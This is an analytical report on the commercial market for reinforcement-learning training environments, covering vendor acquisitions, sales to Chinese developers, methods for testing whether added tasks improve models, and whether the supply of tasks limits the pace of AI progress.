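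Google has made similar deals before. CNA's *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* reports that Google paid $80 million to $90 million in May 2026 to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 researchers, or at most $4.5 million each. If Google paid $1.5 billion for Mechanize, spent a fifth of that on hiring and took on 15 engineers, it would have paid $20 million for each. Google evidently thought recruiting such people one at a time would be too slow or might not work. Such deals also avoid the American antitrust review that a takeover would require, though regulators increasingly see them as a way around merger rules.

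Other developers can still buy from Mechanize, but more than a third of its staff have left, including a founder, so buyers will have to judge whether the remaining staff can keep improving its environments. The engineers who joined Google work mainly on mid-training, in which a model continues to train on predicting tokens, using specially chosen material that sometimes includes trajectories from earlier RL. Google may value their knowledge of training data as much as the environments they built.

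Vendors also buy one another. On 9 July 2026 Mercor acquired Deeptune, a New York start-up that had recreated hundreds of business programs over two years. Deeptune's customers already included frontier developers and Mercor itself. Mercor did not disclose the price (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune less than four months earlier, mainly because he hoped Mercor would buy it. Foody, who has a commercial interest in selling environments, said they had become the main constraint on training.

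A customer can now get an imitation Salesforce and expert-written tasks for it from one company, which saves the work of making two suppliers' products fit together. But a developer that had split its orders between Mercor and Deeptune to avoid depending on either now depends on one company. Deeptune is also no longer an independent alternative for a developer that had stopped working with Mercor, as Meta had.

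Mercor wants to depend less on foundation-model developers. It forecasts that the share of its revenue that comes from them will fall from about 91% to less than a third by 2030, according to 茄子. Its fundraising documents list financial companies such as Citi and Ramp as customers. If the forecast is right, the large developers will have less influence over Mercor's prices and priorities.

### Chinese developers

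Chinese developers buy from many of the same vendors. A Forbes investigation in August 2026 linked Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing to buyers including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Some contracts cover ready-made datasets. In November ChinaTalk reported that at least nine American companies sold data to Chinese developers. The evidence varied by company and, as EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes, doesn't show that all nine sold RL environments. The most specific finding was that Mercor appeared to have sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

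Forbes reported a second-hand estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers all kinds of data work, with no separate figure for environments. Divided equally, it comes to about $83 million a year for each developer, compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments alone.

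Figures for individual vendors are smaller. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), which relays an advocacy group's summary of the Forbes findings, says Chinese developers provide at least $50 million of AfterQuery's recurring revenue and accounted for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue. In December the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling data to Chinese customers. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Foody confirmed that Mercor had such customers but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue.

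Both percentages could be right. If the second quarter accounted for half to two thirds of Mercor's first-half billings, 2% of that quarter's billings would be about $6 million to $8 million. By November Mercor was billing $250 million a month, or $750 million a quarter, so the same Chinese sales would be about 1% of the total. Foody's lower figure therefore doesn't mean that Mercor was withdrawing from China. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to find more customers there, including Chinese model developers.

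It is hard to tell how much these purchases help. Kourabi and Patel believe access to environments, which they think Surge sold, played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They point out that when a developer advertises better PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets, the improvement comes from additional RL. But a developer can build its own office environments, and Z.ai has published methods for generating tasks automatically. A more modest benefit is that a ready-made dataset saves a Chinese developer some of the time it would spend testing training approaches.

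The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has no comparable limits on sales of training data. The advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy wants targeted restrictions on these sales. Such restrictions would hurt Chinese developers most in the first months, while they looked for other suppliers. Kourabi and Patel report that Chinese investors are already trying to set up local vendors that would charge less than Western ones. A ban would give those vendors customers.

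### Companies that own the software

Google owns Gmail, so it doesn't need to build a copy. A vendor can build one without Google's help, but Google can make the job harder. Builders need material from Google's products to make a faithful copy, and Kourabi and Patel report that Google has lowered the rate at which outsiders can collect it.

Amazon can't stop developers from training agents on an imitation of its shop, but it can block those agents from the real site, as it has done with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Kourabi and Patel explain that an agent would let shoppers avoid the advertisements Amazon sells, and that Amazon can use access to its site as leverage in negotiations. In January 2026 they reported that OpenAI was negotiating for access, and that a deal might require OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud and chips. They expected Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict agents as far as antitrust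 law allowed. A developer should therefore check whether a product's owner will let the developer's agent use the real product before paying $300,000 for a copy of it.

Other companies cooperate because agents bring them business. Shopify and Etsy joined OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products through ChatGPT. This allows OpenAI to trade with them but doesn't by itself provide an environment for training agents. A software company could also supply a test version of its product for training. The AI developer would get a copy that behaved exactly like the original, and the software company's customers would get agents that could use the product well. However, the software company would have to show the AI developer how its product works, and the developer might later use that knowledge to compete with it.

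Companies that only use the software have less reason to refuse. Some hire start-ups to train a model for their own work, such as handling Jira tickets, which track software problems. The owners of failed software have even less to protect. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups specifically for their private code, which the buyers can turn into environments.

### How long an advantage lasts

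An exclusive contract gives a developer sole use of one environment, but the vendor's staff still know how to make another. A competitor can commission its own copy of Slack. If that takes three months, and environments go out of date as fast as Halluminate's chief executive claims, the delay is a large part of the environment's useful life. The first developer may get a real advantage, but it will have to keep paying the exclusive price for new environments to stay ahead.

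The suppliers of expert labour are easier to replace. Developers that left Scale had large alternatives within months, and Mercor kept growing without Meta. Workers can also move between vendors, so a lawyer who wrote tasks for Scale can write them for Mercor. Small environment companies may be harder to replace if only a few people know how to build what they sell. Google was willing to discuss paying $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence and part of a 35-person company, which is evidence for this, although Google has enough money that it may pay a lot to save a few months.

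Some advantages could last longer. A developer with exclusive rights to a private code repository can keep others from using its history of bugs and repairs. In a very small specialty, an exclusive contract with the few practitioners willing to write tasks could shut competitors out until someone recruited more. Google's records of how people use its office programs are another lasting advantage, since no data vendor can sell an equivalent.

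A developer can use its contract with a vendor to prepare for losing that vendor. The contract can require the source code for each environment, the guidelines given to contractors and the right to have another vendor maintain the work. It can also let the developer end the agreement if a competitor buys a stake in the vendor. The developer should employ its own people to write specifications and judge finished tasks, because training their replacements would take longer than finding another vendor to supply accounting work.

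## Measuring what additional tasks add to capability

A developer that has paid for 1,000 new expense-claim tasks will want to know whether they improved its model. A higher score after training doesn't show this, because the model might have improved just as much from more training on the developer's existing tasks.

### A fair comparison

The developer needs at least two training runs that start from the same model and use the same amount of computing, one with the new tasks and one without. Suppose it already had 5,000 tasks, has added 1,000, and has enough computing for 960,000 rollouts. The model would attempt each task 192 times in the run with only the old tasks, and 160 times in the run with all 6,000. The new tasks therefore have to improve the model more than the extra attempts at the old ones would. The developer would study difficulty by keeping the number of tasks fixed and replacing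 easy ones with hard ones, and variety by spreading the same number of tasks over more programs.

Both models then take the same tests. More expense claims in the program used for training make a weak test, because the model may have learned where that program puts its buttons or what its grader accepts. A customer's program will have different buttons and no grader. Better tests use an expenses program the model has never seen, then a different office job, then real work that people judge.

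Small differences can also be luck. If a model gets about half of a 500-question test right, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points if the errors are independent, so a two-point gain is very weak evidence of improvement. Results also vary between training runs, which is a reason to do several. But Mercor spent $500,000 on computing for its run on professional tasks. At that price, three runs with each of two sets of tasks would cost $3 million, as much as 3,000 new tasks at $1,000 each. This is probably one reason most published experiments use small models and cheap tasks.

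### More computing on the same tasks

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding computing while keeping the tasks the same. The experiments took more than 400,000 chip-hours. In most of them, the researchers trained a model with eight billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. Adding computing meant training on the same problems again.

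The model's pass rate on the test problems followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. Khatri and colleagues report a B of about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, the model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times, so the last doubling adds only about 4% of the possible gain. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run closely predicted the second half.

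Several changes other than adding tasks raised the ceiling where the curve flattens, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs new tasks. With one common recipe, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it, and a larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much RL computing. The ceiling also rose when Khatri and colleagues stopped using problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. They kept the task collection fixed and left the effect of its size to future work, so their curve doesn't show how much a developer would gain by buying more tasks.

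A developer could still use such curves to compare two sets of tasks. If the new set only makes the curve steeper, training with more compute on the old set would eventually reach the same level, which it couldn't do if the new set raises the ceiling. The difference in ceilings would have to be clearly larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02 across three runs of an identical recipe. A short trial could also lead the developer to choose the wrong set, as some training methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones.

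These curves measure performance on problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, the model kept improving on test problems from the same collection as its training problems after its scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also found that the reliability of predictions from early training depends on the training mixture and what the test covers.

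### Training on one problem

One experiment seems to show that a developer needs very few tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems that included that one. Its average across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

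Another problem that worked almost as well was to find the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do every step except the last, a cube root, and the answer key gives 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. Using fewer problems did not reduce the computing needed, since each update used 1,024 attempts and the longest runs had about 2,000 updates, or about two million attempts.

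Much of the improvement came from learning to format answers. The scoring program extracts the final answer from a box, and before training only 60% of the model's responses on MATH-500 contained one. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model whenever the program could extract an answer, whether or not it was correct. With the 1,209 problems, this alone raised the MATH-500 score to 65.0%, about three quarters of the full gain. Rewarding correct answers added another 8.6 points, so better formatting doesn't explain the whole gain.

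The model may also have memorized some of the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a larger version of the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any.

Memorization could explain why even random rewards seem to improve a model's test scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. When Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They conclude that the test had leaked into the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as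 open, because the training algorithm may amplify useful habits the model already has, and some researchers report gains from random rewards in other model families.

One problem went less far with some other models, as their average scores on the same six tests show.

| Starting model | Before RL | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
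| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model | 2.0% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| A 1.5-billion-weight model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers | 37.4% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

The last of the three models is the most like a frontier developer's, because it had already learned to reason at length. Training it on one problem produced 59% of the gain from the full set, and training it on 16 produced 90%. A few tasks can therefore bring out much of what a model learned earlier. But these models had been trained on a lot of mathematics, and a single tax task would probably bring out less in a model trained on few tax ledgers.

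### When a test rewards the format

A model's score on tests outside its training domain can also rise only because the format of its answers changed. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models that developers had trained by RL, mainly on mathematics, and then tested on general multiple-choice questions. On a question about a runner's average speed, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a scoring program that reads only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct.

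On 500 questions from the same science test, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while a program that accepts either format measured a gain of 9.8 points from the same answers. For four pairs of models with about seven billion weights each, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain on three multiple-choice tests to format, since the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 after accounting for it. The share was 77% when other language models read the responses instead.

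The 82% doesn't apply to every model. In a larger pair with 32 billion weights, trained by a different recipe, almost none of the gain was due to format. Lyu also ran the tests with his own prompts instead of reproducing the developers' published results. A developer can check its own results without new training by rescoring both models' saved answers with a program that accepts several formats.

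### More tasks or more kinds of task

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more attempts in the same environment, adding tasks that follow the same rules, and adding environments with new rules. For the expenses program, these would be more attempts at the same claims, more claims, and a different company with its own program and policies.

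*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the third. They built 400 small environments by hand, each a program that generates one type of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answer. They kept 50 for testing, so the model had never practised any type of problem in the test. Results on those 50 consistently improved as they trained the model on more of the others, up to 256. This is much better evidence of a general skill than a higher score on new Sudokus from a generator the model has already trained on.

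They then took ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that its developers had trained for more than 20,000 chip-hours, until it stopped improving. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. Further training on its original tasks raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing.

Variety may not explain all of the improvement, because the new environments also adjust their difficulty. Each starts with its easiest problems and adds harder ones whenever the model solves 90% of those at the current top level. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of this adjustment separately by training in a single environment with either fixed or adjustable difficulty. Fixed ranges either became too easy or wasted many attempts on unsuitable problems. The adjustable version did better, including on the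 50 unfamiliar environments. A developer that sees little benefit from new tasks should therefore check their difficulty before deciding it needs more kinds of work.

*EnvFactory* compared training on 50, 75 and 85 environments in which a model calls software tools. Going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain could have been smaller even if every environment were equally useful. The later environments may well have overlapped with earlier ones, as the paper suggests, but steps of equal size would have tested this better.

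Comparisons between task collections are harder to interpret when several things change at once. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained one Llama model on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and another on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The second model did better on mathematics tests and was more likely to solve a coding problem at least once in ten attempts. The paper attributes these gains to the variety of environments, but the two sets of problems also came from different sources.

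### From mathematics and code to office work

Mathematics and coding tasks are plentiful and fairly easy to grade, so a developer would save a lot of money if training on them also improved office work. Experiments in other fields show that skills can carry over. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained only on games improved by 21.8% at algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognition tasks, even though it did poorly at the games. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a Qwen model gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whichever of four subjects it trained on, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly when it trained on those subjects.

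The 20-point gain is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. If training on a single problem or rewarding format can greatly improve a Qwen model's mathematics, training on science may only help the model use mathematics it already knew. The logic and puzzle results are more informative because performance on those tasks did not improve so easily.

Transfer can also work in only one direction, or make a model worse at other tasks. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several answers. Training on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. According to *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training a model to solve mathematics problems improved its puzzle-solving but often made its coding worse.

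The effect of additional tasks also depends on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every task. A developer therefore can't assume that a transfer result from another company's model will hold for its own.

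To find out why, they compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three strategies in 16 attempts, while the trained model used one based on binary search every time. RL seems to strengthen strategies that worked in training, which helps on new tasks that need those strategies and hurts on tasks that need different ones. For example, a model that has learned to work out every answer alone might be less likely to ask a client for a missing receipt.

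A model's score can also improve while its range of strategies narrows. After training, the models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. When the original model rarely succeeds, training can improve both results. On the BoxNet task, Qwen's first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Developers should measure success on the first attempt and over many attempts, because a model that has become more consistent may still have lost a skill that later training could have built on.

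*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to office work because it includes open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. It found that models improved on such requests only when a reward model scored their answers, and improved more when the training requests were also open-ended. An exact grader soon stopped helping, whatever the requests were. But training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. If this holds for larger models, mathematics tasks are a poor substitute for writing tasks, which may also improve mathematics somewhat.

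A founder who builds environments also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities, and another interviewee said that "math might be shrinking". The founder may benefit if developers buy other kinds of environment, but DeepSeek's RL on coding and search similarly failed to improve its model's use of other tools. These experiments mostly use puzzles, exams, chat and simple tools, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would prepare a whole tax return. The evidence so far suggests that training on mathematics and code helps with the reasoning in office work but doesn't replace training on office tasks.

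### From one program to another

Transfer between programs looks more promising. Training on WebHarbor's copied websites, for example, prepared a small model for live sites it had not practised on. Many websites have search boxes, menus and forms, so a model can reuse much of what it learns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that training in text-based worlds helped models with other environments and tasks. A training recipe developed on text adventures also worked for household tasks and software repairs, according to the paper, but this does not by itself show that skills transfer, because a recipe can work in a new field even if the model has to learn that field from the beginning.

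Training on a narrow selection of environments can reduce capability. In the *Agent World Model* experiments, training on only ten made a small model much worse. For expense claims, a developer might therefore do better with several simple programs than with one perfect copy, and should keep at least one program out of training for testing.

A model that can use any expenses program may still not know which expenses a company allows. Skill with software probably transfers more easily than professional judgment, but a single score for office tasks combines the two. A developer can measure them separately by testing the model on familiar rules in a new program and on new rules in a familiar program. If the model fails only the second test, adding another simulated program to its training won't help much.

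### How much data the developer needs

The stronger the transfer between occupations, the fewer tasks a developer has to buy for each new one. The developer can measure transfer by counting how many accounting tasks, for example, a model needs to reach a given standard with and without earlier training on other jobs. If earlier training cuts the number from 5,000 to 1,000, transfer has reduced the tasks needed by 80%.

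Suppose every occupation needs 5,000 tasks without transfer from the others, each task costs $1,000, and a developer wants to cover all 923 occupations in the US government's O*NET database. The first occupation needs all 5,000 tasks, and transfer reduces the number needed for each of the rest.

| Tasks saved by transfer | Tasks per further occupation | Total tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
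| None | 5,000 | 4.6 million | $4.6 billion |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2.3 million | $2.3 billion |
| 90% | 500 | 466,000 | $466 million |
| 99% | 50 | 51,100 | $51 million |

The 5,000 is only an illustration, and many of the 923 occupations consist largely of physical work that a language model can't do. Transfer will also differ between occupations, since a bookkeeper's work has more in common with an accountant's than with a nurse's. But the cost varies by a factor of 90 depending on the strength of transfer, far more than a developer could save by negotiating with vendors, so it can be worth paying for a good transfer experiment before placing a large order.

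Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how much work lacks even a test. It matches 29 benchmarks to the 18,797 activities that O*NET lists for 923 occupations. An activity counts as covered if a language model judges that at least five benchmark questions involve it. In total, 924 activities in 208 occupations are covered. Those occupations average about 4.4 covered activities each, while O*NET lists an average of 20 activities per occupation.

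Coverage is concentrated in a few fields. At least one activity is covered in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare occupations and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on activities with little or no coverage.

The map counts benchmarks, most of them public, not the tasks developers use for training. A developer could own thousands of private nursing tasks that don't appear on it. The map includes only 29 benchmarks and omits many others, including some that leading models already pass easily. Mercor warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. As a seller, Mercor also benefits when customers see large gaps.

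A gap in benchmark coverage doesn't always mean that a developer needs new training tasks. The benchmarks cover many of a lawyer's activities but almost none of a legal secretary's. A model trained to draft contracts may already handle most of a secretary's documents, but it may fail at scheduling and court filings. A developer could check this with a small test of the secretary's job before paying for 5,000 training tasks.

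## Judging whether supply limits the pace of progress

A developer can test whether 5,000 nursing tasks improve its own model by training with and without them, but nobody can double the whole industry's supply of good tasks to see whether models improve faster. Outsiders can only look for the effects that a shortage would have, and public evidence covers some of these much better than others.

| Test | What a shortage might look like | Public evidence |
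|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | Tasks take up a large or growing part of the budget | Some, from a company filing and press reports |
| Price trend | The same task costs more each year | Scattered prices, none for the same task at two dates |
| Delivery delay | Developers wait longer for usable tasks | Almost none |
| Idle computing | Chips meant for RL have nothing to train on | None on tasks, but good evidence of demand for chips |
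| Disrupted supply | Models improve more slowly after a vendor drops out | Two cases, both brief |

### Spending on tasks and on computing

In Barber and Denain's comparison, Anthropic's reported $1 billion for environments is about 5% of OpenAI's projected $19 billion of R&D computing for 2026, but Anthropic is a different and smaller company. The share falls to 2% if the comparison uses OpenAI's computing for all purposes, for which it has committed about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

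Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public, made a comparison within one company possible on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The $1 billion was for a year starting around September 2025, so if Anthropic spent it evenly, about $500 million would fall in those six months.

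| Anthropic's computing, first half of 2026 | Amount | $500 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $8.95 billion | 5.6% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At most 8.4% |
| Final training runs only | About $570 million | 88% |

The last row is a guess based on an estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6% of its R&D computing in 2024, and the rest went to experiments and other work. If Anthropic's share was similar, it may have planned to spend nearly as much on environments as on its final runs.

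ddkang reaches the opposite conclusion from Barber and Denain by counting different costs. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares data vendors' revenue with the cost of training compute alone, and concludes that human data costs more and will become the bottleneck. But developers also use tasks in experiments, so total R&D spending is a better guide to how they divide a research budget.

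All of these shares depend on a plan that a news outlet reported, and nobody has published what Anthropic actually spent. Its computing bill has also grown since then, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), more than in the whole first half. If Anthropic still spent $250 million a quarter on environments, that spending had fallen to about 2.5% of its total computing bill.

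Spending on tasks has probably grown too. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025), Millidge thought it plausible that developers' spending on data was growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as their spending on computing, though he said he lacked the data to claim it. Mercor's gross run rate grew faster than that, from $500 million in September 2025 to $3 billion in November 2026. But Mercor was also taking customers from competitors, so the market as a whole must have grown more slowly.

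*Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, says there are no good statistics on the total but cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for the year. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the vendors' own figures. Mercor billed about $361 million in 2025, Surge's annualised revenue was close to $1 billion, and Scale AI had expected $2 billion before many of its customers left. To reach $10 billion, the estimates would have to include a lot of in-house work, licensed text or sales by smaller vendors.

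### Why a small share proves little

An input can limit progress even if it makes up a small share of spending. Suppose a training run needs $95 million of computing and $5 million of tasks, and neither is useful without the other. If vendors deliver only half the tasks, the developer saves $2.5 million but loses half the value of the run. The shortage also reduces tasks' share of spending from 5% to 2.6%.

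The share of the budget spent on tasks is more informative when a developer can buy as many good tasks as it wants at the going price. It would then keep buying until another dollar spent on tasks was worth no more than another dollar spent on computing. If tasks were 5% of the budget, 10% more of them would be worth about as much as a 0.5% larger budget. Whether a small share means that tasks matter little therefore depends on whether developers can get the tasks they want, which the other tests help show.

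### Prices, delays and idle chips

If developers are competing for too few tasks, the price of a given kind of task should rise. The few published prices for 2026 show no clear rise. Pay at Mercor also seems fairly steady, at about $85 an hour in October 2025 and roughly $80 to $110 in the second quarter of 2026. ddkang writes that the cost of human labour has consistently increased, but average pay can rise because vendors are hiring more radiologists and fewer copywriters.

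Mercor's gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. This could be because customers had few alternatives and tolerated a higher margin, but it could also be because Mercor sold more ready-made datasets, which cost it little to sell again. Overall, prices show no clear sign of a worsening shortage, though they might not reveal one in which developers pay the usual price for worse tasks.

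Delays would be better evidence of a supply limit than prices, since the largest developers can afford almost any price that vendors have quoted. Buyers know how long it takes from placing an order to accepting usable tasks, but none of them publish this. The closest evidence comes from Barber and Denain's interviews, where one founder's revenue was limited by production, which implies that he had more demand than he could meet. Another founder had seen "substantially more in-housing". Developers might do this because they are tired of waiting, but they might also want to save money or protect their plans.

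Idle chips are a poor test of whether supply limits progress, because chips have other uses. In its filing, Anthropic describes its computing as a single resource shared by all its work. It says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". If Anthropic ran out of RL tasks, it could use the chips to answer customers instead. Other developers probably could too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold.

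A developer can run a better version of this test internally by counting the RL runs it postponed for lack of tasks and the rollouts that taught its model nothing. In the LEGO-RL project, about half of the groups of attempts could not change the model because every attempt in the group got the same result. More suitable tasks would have made better use of the chips that ran those attempts.

Low use of computing for RL is also ambiguous, since a lab could be short of either tasks or computing. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much computing for post-training as for pre-training. They expected successful Chinese data vendors to speed up the move to RL, which implies that a shortage of tasks was holding it back, but they added that the move would also depend on having enough computing.

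The disruptions at Scale AI and Mercor are the closest thing to an experiment on whether supply limits progress, but they test dependence on one vendor more than dependence on tasks. Scale's customers had other large suppliers within months, and Mercor's other big customers stayed after Meta stopped work. A real test would require total supply to fall for long enough to affect a generation of models, which has not happened.

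### If computing grows faster than tasks

Computing at the leading developers is growing very fast. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times as high as a year earlier. Nobody knows how fast the supply of usable tasks is growing. Suppose it doubles each year while computing grows fourfold.

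The result depends on how well one input can make up for the other. If they substitute for each other fairly well, a simple formula for the combined input is

combined input = computing^0.8 × tasks^0.2

The weights mean that 1% more computing adds about 0.8% to the combined input, while 1% more tasks adds about 0.2%. In one year the combined input grows by a factor of 4^0.8 × 2^0.2, or about 3.5. If each input is useless without the other, the combined input can grow only as fast as the scarcer one, tasks, which double in a year.

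| Growth after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| Usable tasks | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| Combined, if the inputs substitute | 3.5× | 12× | 42× |
| Combined, if each is useless without the other | 2× | 4× | 8× |

The gap is modest in the first year and fivefold by the third. The last row also assumes that the developer starts with no spare tasks. If it started with four times as many tasks as it could use, its computing power would take two years to catch up, and the shortage would not be visible until then.

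Greenblatt thinks a fourfold gain in effective computing produces only about half a year of progress, which lets us roughly estimate the effect of additional tasks. In the first case, doubling the supply of tasks has the same effect as adding 19% more computing, or about three weeks of progress. In the second, it doubles the combined input, which adds about three months. This is a large difference for a developer deciding how much of its managers' time to spend finding tasks.

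Experiments suggest that the truth lies between the two. Khatri and colleagues found that additional computing on a fixed set of mathematics problems improved the model quickly at first and then hardly at all. More computing could therefore substitute for additional tasks early in the run but not near the end. The weight of 0.2 is also an assumption. At 0.5, the combined input would grow 2.8-fold in the first year.

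The supply of tasks may not fall behind computing at every lab. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI's R&D computing will only about double in 2026, and a supply of tasks that doubled each year would keep up with that. Growth in computing may also slow at all labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI may quickly take a larger share of the world's computing in the next few years, but that further growth would then require an economic transformation.

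For now, developers are preparing to use much more computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. If two thirds of that went to R&D and Anthropic spent 8% as much on environments, it alone would buy about $5.5 billion worth of them a year, nearly twice Mercor's gross run rate in November.

### Whether more environments would speed up progress

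Barber and Denain call tasks a key bottleneck because a developer that uses more computing for RL without varied, high-quality tasks risks wasting much of it. They cite the AI researcher Kevin Lu, who has argued that increasing the supply of environments is one of the main challenges for continued progress. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training and from using more computing for RL. These gains show how much RL can achieve, but OpenAI was adding computing and tasks at the same time, so either could have contributed more.

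Mechanize, which sells environments, has made the boldest case. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (June 2025) wrote that RL was still at the stage language models had reached before GPT-3, when developers trained a separate model for each narrow task. GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples because OpenAI had trained it on an enormous range of text. Barnett et al. expected RL on thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect.

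Barnett and colleagues estimated how much material an RL run as large as a frontier model's pre-training would need, measuring tasks by the time a person would take to do them. By their count, DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Its RL used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the larger run would use roughly 1,000 times as many. With the same number of attempts per task, that run would need tasks that take a person about 6,000 years. They round this to 10,000 and stress that it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Four times as many attempts at each task would cut the requirement to a quarter.

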